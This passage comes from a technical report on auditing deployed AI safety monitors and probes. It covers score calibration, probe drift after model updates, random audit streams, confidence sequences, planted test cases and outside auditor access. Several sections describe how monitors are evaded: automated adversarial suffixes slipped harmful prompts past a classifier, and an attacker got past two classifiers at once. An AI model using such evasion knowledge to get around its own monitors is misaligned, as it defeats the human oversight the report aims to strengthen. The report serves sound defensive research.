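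Using a pilot sample to set the split improved the estimates for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems but for only one of the eight preference tests. The ordinary 95% intervals for the question-answering systems contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considers a more favourable case, in which a grader predicts human ratings well in one group and poorly in another. It calculates that giving the first group fewer human reviews reduces the total needed by up to 12.9%.

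Rogan–Gladen calls for a different division, between exchanges that are truly harmful and truly harmless. By Choi and colleagues' formula, the best ratio of harmful to harmless labels is

θ√(r(1 − r)) : (1 − θ)√(f(1 − f)).

In the example, this means about 67 harmful exchanges and 933 harmless ones. The margin would shrink only from 2.0 points to 1.9. At a prevalence of 2%, the judge would have to label about 3,350 random exchanges to find 67 harmful ones.

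### Calibrating scores to the judge

Score calibration adjusts the monitor's scores so that, of the inputs scored 0.3, the judge would label about 30% harmful. The average calibrated score over all traffic is then another estimate of the rate of harm. With calibrated scores, a developer can also weigh how bad a miss is against how bad a false alarm is when setting a threshold.

A common method first converts each score s to log-odds, z = ln(s/(1 − s)), and then computes a new score

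s′ = σ(a + bz),

where σ is the same function that turns a linear probe's output into a number between 0 and 1. The developer chooses a and b to minimize cross-entropy against the judge's labels, weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. A value of b below 1 makes extreme scores more moderate. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.67. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises, but it needs enough labels to place the steps, and harmful examples may be too few.

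The labels must reflect the traffic the monitor will handle. Suppose a developer calibrates a monitor on a test set that is half harmful, then uses it where 0.1% of inputs are harmful. In the test set, a score of 0.9 means the odds of harm are nine to one. In use, if the harmful and harmless inputs are otherwise of the same kinds, the odds for that score are about 999 times lower, so the chance of harm is about 0.9%.

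Applying the same increasing function to every score keeps the scores in the same order, so the monitor's AUROC and its recall at any given false-positive rate don't change.

### Calibration within groups

Scores can be calibrated on average but badly wrong for particular kinds of input. Suppose a monitor gives 1,000 exchanges a score of 0.3:

| Language | Exchanges | Harmful by the judge | Share harmful |
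|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| Other languages | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

The score is right overall, but a threshold of 0.5 would let through all 200 exchanges in other languages, most of which are harmful. A single calibration curve can't correct this because it maps every score of 0.3 to the same value.

Multicalibration requires the scores to be approximately right within every group on a list and at every level of score. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) states the condition for each group g and score band I as

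|E[(y − s) × 1(g, I)]| ≤ α √E[s(1 − s) × 1(g)].

E is the average over all traffic, 1(·) is 1 for inputs in the named group or band and 0 otherwise, and α sets the tolerance. An algorithm looks for groups and bands that break this rule, adjusts their scores and repeats. In the example, it would lower the English scores towards 0.2 and raise the others towards 0.7. This changes how the exchanges are ranked, so it can improve recall as well as calibration.

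The condition is much looser for small groups. When α = 0.01 and every member of a group scores 0.3, the group's average score can be wrong by at most 0.6 percentage points if the group makes up half of traffic, but by as much as 32 points if it makes up 200 exchanges in a million. A developer who cares about a rare kind of dangerous request needs a stricter tolerance for it, and enough of the judge's labels to check that the monitor meets that tolerance.

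CallM, the method in the October 2026 study, applies multicalibration to language models that predict which of two answers people will prefer. These models may favour the answer shown first, the longer answer, or an answer from their own model family. CallM treats each bias as a calibration error in a group of comparisons. It learns corrections from human labels, using the original score and a numerical representation of the text. On five benchmarks, it reduced calibration errors both in groups the researchers had named and in other groups, and it also improved the models' predictions.

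CallM can correct the scores for a group that nobody has named if the representation captures the pattern of errors in that group. Naming the group gives a stronger guarantee because the algorithm can then check it directly. But the study proves that a bias can survive when the representation captures neither the group nor the errors. In its example, the scores are perfectly calibrated overall but remain wrong within the group. A new kind of attack that looks harmless in the monitor's representation could be such a group. The benchmarks tested preferences between answers, so they don't show how well the method would work on rare attacks.

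### A corrected total still contains the misses

These corrections to a rate don't change the monitor's verdict on any exchange. In the example of 100,000 exchanges, the corrected rate of 2% implies about 2,000 harmful ones. The monitor flags about 1,000 of them, and the other 1,000 or so are among the 97,000 it passed. The judge identified only ten of these missed exchanges in its sample. More labels would make the estimate of 1,000 more precise, but the monitor would still pass the same exchanges.

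Even a calibrated score is an average over many similar inputs. If one of 10,000 requests that resemble recipes is a disguised request for a poison, a score of 0.0001 for each is perfectly calibrated. The monitor would pass all 10,000, including the dangerous one.

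## Auditing the monitor after deployment

An estimate of a monitor's recall applies to the traffic, model and judge used to produce it, and any of these can change after launch without triggering an error. If recall halves, the monitor still scores every exchange but raises fewer flags, which can look like a drop in harmful exchanges.

| What changes | Example | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
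| Traffic | A new product brings in users who write in another language | Compare recent scores with earlier ones, then send a random sample to the judge |
| The monitored model | Fine-tuning alters the activations that a probe reads | Run stored exchanges through both versions and compare the monitor's verdicts one by one |
| The written policy | The developer bans a kind of request it used to allow | Have experts relabel a fixed set of exchanges under the new policy, then test the monitor and the judge on it |
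| The judge | A vendor updates the model behind it | Have the judge re-score exchanges that people have already labelled |
| Attackers' behaviour | A new disguise spreads | Label a random sample of unflagged exchanges, run a second classifier, and plant test cases |

### Probes after a model update

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, then tested them, without retraining, after 12 kinds of update to the models. The probes' AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in only 1% to 3% of cases after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes fewer resources to run.

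The damage depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of the tests on probes for personal information showed a large drop, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. For probes that detect harmful requests, the median loss was only 0.024 in AUROC but ten percentage points in recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the models still represented what the original probes had detected, but in a different direction. In a smaller test, Duan repaired all 111 damaged probes by realigning the new activations with the old ones, which required no labels. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that probes performed worse after fine-tuning, while quantization alone did not cause a comparable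 drop. Developers should therefore retest probes after every fine-tune, and they need labelled exchanges to confirm that a repair worked.

### Comparing verdicts one by one

Comparing a monitor's accuracy before and after an update can miss most of what changed. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured this for two changes that should not matter: how many inputs a server processes together and how precisely it does its arithmetic, both of which affect rounding. Khatri trained 768 probes on three open models, using film reviews and text-message spam, and compared verdicts on the same inputs across pairs of runs.

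| Where the probe reads | Change in accuracy (points) | Verdicts that changed | Verdicts that changed, same generated text | Verdicts that changed, different text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.04 | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.18 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 0.23 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 0.31 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

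Accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine because most of the changes cancelled out. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts switched in one direction and 6,813 in the other. Most of the changes came from differences in the text, which arose when rounding led the model to choose a different word and the rest of its answer then diverged.

The probes were stable when the text stayed the same. But the tests covered only two simple tasks on fairly small models, and Khatri expects safety probes with strict thresholds to be more sensitive. Larger changes, such as a new version of the monitor, can also produce corrections and new errors that cancel out in the accuracy figure. If an update corrects 500 verdicts and introduces 500 new errors, accuracy stays the same, even if the new errors include every weapons request. Developers should report how many individual verdicts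 changed, in which direction, and for which types of input. They should also store the original answers, because an auditor who regenerates one may get different text and a different verdict.

### Running a new monitor silently

Before replacing a monitor, a developer can run the new one on live traffic while only the old one's verdicts take effect. The judge then reads the exchanges on which the two disagree. Suppose there are 600 of these in a million:

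| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Only the old monitor flagged | 30 | 370 |
| Only the new monitor flagged | 50 | 150 |

The new monitor catches 20 more harmful exchanges and raises 220 fewer false alarms. But it misses 30 harmful exchanges that the old one catches. If most of those concern weapons, the developer might keep the old monitor for that topic.

A silent run doesn't measure either monitor's recall, because the judge reads only the cases where the two monitors disagree. It also can't show how attackers will adapt to the new monitor, because they never encounter its refusals.

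### A random audit stream

To find what the monitor misses, the developer can send the judge a random sample of all traffic, say one exchange in 1,000, regardless of the monitor's score. The sampling rate can differ between strata, but each stratum's rate should stay the same over time. Otherwise, a change in the results might only reflect a change in the sampling.

Auditors should also break results down by topic. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a drop in the quality of a language model's answers on one topic, of a kind the cheap monitor could not detect. A single alarm for all topics never went off, even when the judge read 30% of the traffic, but separate alarms for each topic detected the drop.

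The stream's main weakness is that it is slow. If 0.1% of exchanges are harmful, 1,000 labels will include one harmful exchange on average. Developers will want to check the results as they come in, but ordinary statistical methods don't account for repeated checks.

### Repeated looks and confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one planned look. Suppose a developer computes a new interval from each week's labels and raises an alarm whenever it excludes the expected rate. Even if nothing changes all year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

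1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

When each week's labels are added to the earlier ones, successive checks share data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly but don't stop accumulating. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally good models. With a single planned check, two ordinary methods gave wrong rankings in 3.3% and 3.6% of runs. With 200 checks, those rates rose to 30% and 51%, compared with 1.6% for a method designed for repeated checks.

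A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new label, that satisfies

P(every interval contains the true value) ≥ 95%.

The developer can inspect the results after every label and stop at any point without weakening this guarantee. In exchange, the interval at any single inspection is usually wider.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to place imaginary bets. Suppose a monitor is supposed to miss 10% of harmful exchanges. The developer starts with a stake of 1 and, for each harmful exchange that the judge finds in the audit stream, multiplies the stake by

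1 + 2(z − 0.1),

where z is 1 if the monitor missed the exchange and 0 if it caught it. A miss multiplies the stake by 2.8 and a catch multiplies it by 0.8. While the miss rate really is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bets are fair. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the stake has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If it does reach 20, the developer can reject the 10% figure.

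If the miss rate is 30% from the start, the stake will typically reach 20 after about 20 harmful exchanges. At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding that many requires labeling about 20,000 randomly chosen exchanges. A later rise in the miss rate takes longer to detect because the stake tends to shrink while the monitor is working as expected. To get an interval for the miss rate, the developer runs such bets against every possible rate, in both directions and with a higher threshold for rejection, and keeps the rates they do not reject.

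*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to audit a set of 33,403 labels on wildlife records from Kenya. The method needed a median of 603 expert checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an older confidence sequence. It directs checks towards groups of records where the correct labels are hardest to predict, but keeps sampling every group. The guarantee holds even if those predictions are poor. However, a margin of two points is too wide to measure a harm rate of 0.1%, so a safety audit would need many more checks.

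### Watching the scores

A monitor's scores are available immediately and need no labels. A common test compares recent scores with a reference set from an earlier period, using

D = max |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. An alarm goes off when this largest gap exceeds a limit.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this method on four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift. In 86.8% of 800 tests, the alarm went off after the shift began and did not go off on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm took about 40 inputs on average. But Leong created the shifts by following harmless prompts with mostly harmful ones. A classifier that correctly flagged every new prompt would also have set off the alarm, so the tests show that the method detects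 changed scores, not that it detects lost accuracy.

Ordinary variety in harmless traffic can also trigger a monitor. When Leong tested one classifier on harmless traffic from several sources, including code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm threshold using representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

The method is weakest against successful attacks, because a harmful input that evades the monitor gets a score like that of a harmless one. Leong tested the alarm on scores from DeBERTa, a classifier with 86 million parameters, using 22 harmful prompts altered to evade it. The alarm missed them in 38 of 40 runs. The set was small, and the alarm might detect a larger attack, but it can't be expected to reveal the occasional harmful prompt that the monitor confidently scores as harmless.

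### Alarms from a second classifier

An input altered to fool one classifier may not fool another. Leong used an automated search to add short strings of text to 100 harmful prompts, and DeBERTa then scored 49 of them as safe. Comparing DeBERTa's scores with those of Llama Guard 3 raised an alarm on 37 of the 49, or 75.5% (95% interval 62% to 85%). Random strings of the same length raised an alarm only 12.2% of the time, so gibberish alone does not explain the disagreement. A classifier with the same architecture as DeBERTa but different earlier training raised an alarm on 46 of the 49.

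In a separate test with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, disagreement between the models flagged only one of 50 harmful prompts, because both models already judged the content harmful, with average scores of about 0.8. Disagreement would also fail to flag a harmful prompt that both models scored as safe, which is more worrying. Monitors can miss the same cases, as Karne's did, so a developer can't treat agreement between classifiers as evidence of safety.

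An attacker who knows about the second classifier can also target it. Leong tested this with two closely related classifiers and an attacker who had full access to both. Of 13 prompts that both classifiers initially scored as harmful, the attacker got six past both.

When only the second classifier scores an input as harmful, Leong recommends escalating it or sending it to a person. When the scores have shifted but both classifiers flag the input, he recommends investigating the shift and labelling a sample.

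### Planted test cases

A developer can also insert known harmful exchanges into live traffic and count how many the monitor catches. If 0.1% of exchanges are harmful, the developer would have to label about 100,000 randomly sampled exchanges to find 100 harmful ones, but can plant 100 in a day. Planted exchanges also test the software around the monitor, such as the step that passes it the text.

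*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) uses injected attacks to test a system that estimates whether a safety classifier's verdicts are correct under the developer's own policy. In a dedicated test, the system detected all ten attack campaigns, each of which used a category of harm left out of the system's training. It also caught up to 81% of the unsafe content that the original classifiers had missed, without retraining them. The system could help when the written policy changes, though someone still has to label examples under the new policy.

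Planted cases measure a monitor's recall only on similar cases, and Leong's test material shows how far they can drift from what the developer intended. He reviewed a sample of harmful prompts that a language model had paraphrased and found that about 14% to 20% had turned into refusals. In another set, the software cut long texts to their first 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 before the classifiers read them. The classifiers still raised alarms, in response to the harmless text around the missing passages.

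People should therefore read planted cases exactly as the monitor receives them. The developer can also check whether a simple classifier can tell planted cases from real ones, much as McKenzie and colleagues used word counts to screen their synthetic data. Harmful exchanges that the monitor missed in the audit stream are a good basis for new planted cases. If a monitor catches 95% of planted cases but only 60% of the harmful exchanges in the stream, the planted cases are probably too easy.

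### Auditing the judge

If the judge becomes stricter, the monitor will appear to miss more, even if neither the monitor nor the traffic has changed. To tell whether the judge had changed, Li had it re-score one answer from a fixed set of 200 that people had already rated for every five new answers it might be asked to judge. New traffic can't affect these old answers, so a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings must come from the judge.

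Li tested this by switching the judge from one Gemini model to another, which changed its average scores by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With only 50 answers, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in 7% of runs. When the judge had not changed, an ordinary test repeated after every re-scored answer raised false alarms in 75% of runs on the first dataset, compared with 3% for a test built on bets.

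Averages can hide changes in a judge too. When Li changed the judge model, the average score on one measure, correctness, moved by only 0.008, but the two judges gave the same score to just 70% of answers.

A fixed set also can't show that a judge fails on a new kind of attack. To find such failures, a human expert has to label a fresh sample of exchanges the judge has already labeled, including some it called harmless, without seeing its verdicts. Comparing the expert's labels with the judge's gives the judge's misses and false alarms for each class of input.

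Repeat labels are a cheaper check. The developer sends the same exchange to the judge twice, without revealing that it is a repeat. If the two verdicts differ on a share q of exchanges, the judge's average error rate is at least q/2, because one verdict in each differing pair must be wrong. A judge that gives different verdicts on 10% of exchanges is wrong at least 5% of the time. It could be wrong far more often, because repeat labels don't reveal errors the judge makes both times.

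Severe cases justify a panel of experts who label each case independently before discussing their disagreements. If each of three experts is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. Voting reduces errors less when the experts tend to make the same mistakes. The developer should keep the individual labels, because they show which cases were doubtful.

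An audit should also count how often the monitor returns no verdict. When Leong limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens each, none returned a valid score on any of 100 attempts, because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. His software had recorded such empty responses as a default score. To return a valid score half the time, OpenAI's o3 needed about 46 tokens on harmless prompts and 117 on harmful prompts with added strings. The harmful prompts also differed in length, so their harmfulness may not explain the gap. Still, a token limit tested only on harmless prompts could leave harmful ones without a verdict.

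### What an outside auditor would need to see

An outside auditor can't check a monitor's recall from its flags alone. The auditor would need:

- the written policy, the thresholds, and the dates of every change to the model, monitor and judge;
- the random audit sample, with each exchange's chance of selection, the monitor's score, the judge's verdict and any missing verdicts;
- the experts' blind relabels of the judge's verdicts, by class of harm;
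- the planted cases and their results, along with a log of alarms and what the developer did about them;
- the ability to draw a new sample and submit new test cases.

OpenAI has given the UK AI Security Institute some access of this kind. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the institute received prototypes of OpenAI's biological safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and the monitors' written reasoning. OpenAI also switched off some protections so testers could examine the others separately. The institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. The access was voluntary and meant for finding attacks, and the list doesn't include a labelled random sample of real traffic, which an auditor would need to estimate how much harm the monitors miss.

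Standards for monitoring AI systems after launch are at an early stage. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects views from workshops held by NIST, the US standards agency. Participants described a lack of trusted standards, and one said it is often unclear what to monitor. Privacy is another obstacle, since activity logs may contain personal data that a developer can't legally share without consent. The report describes these problems but sets no requirements.

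In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai argues that the accord has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors, though her firm sells such assessments. Much will depend on whether the new standards give auditors access to exchanges that the monitors did not flag.
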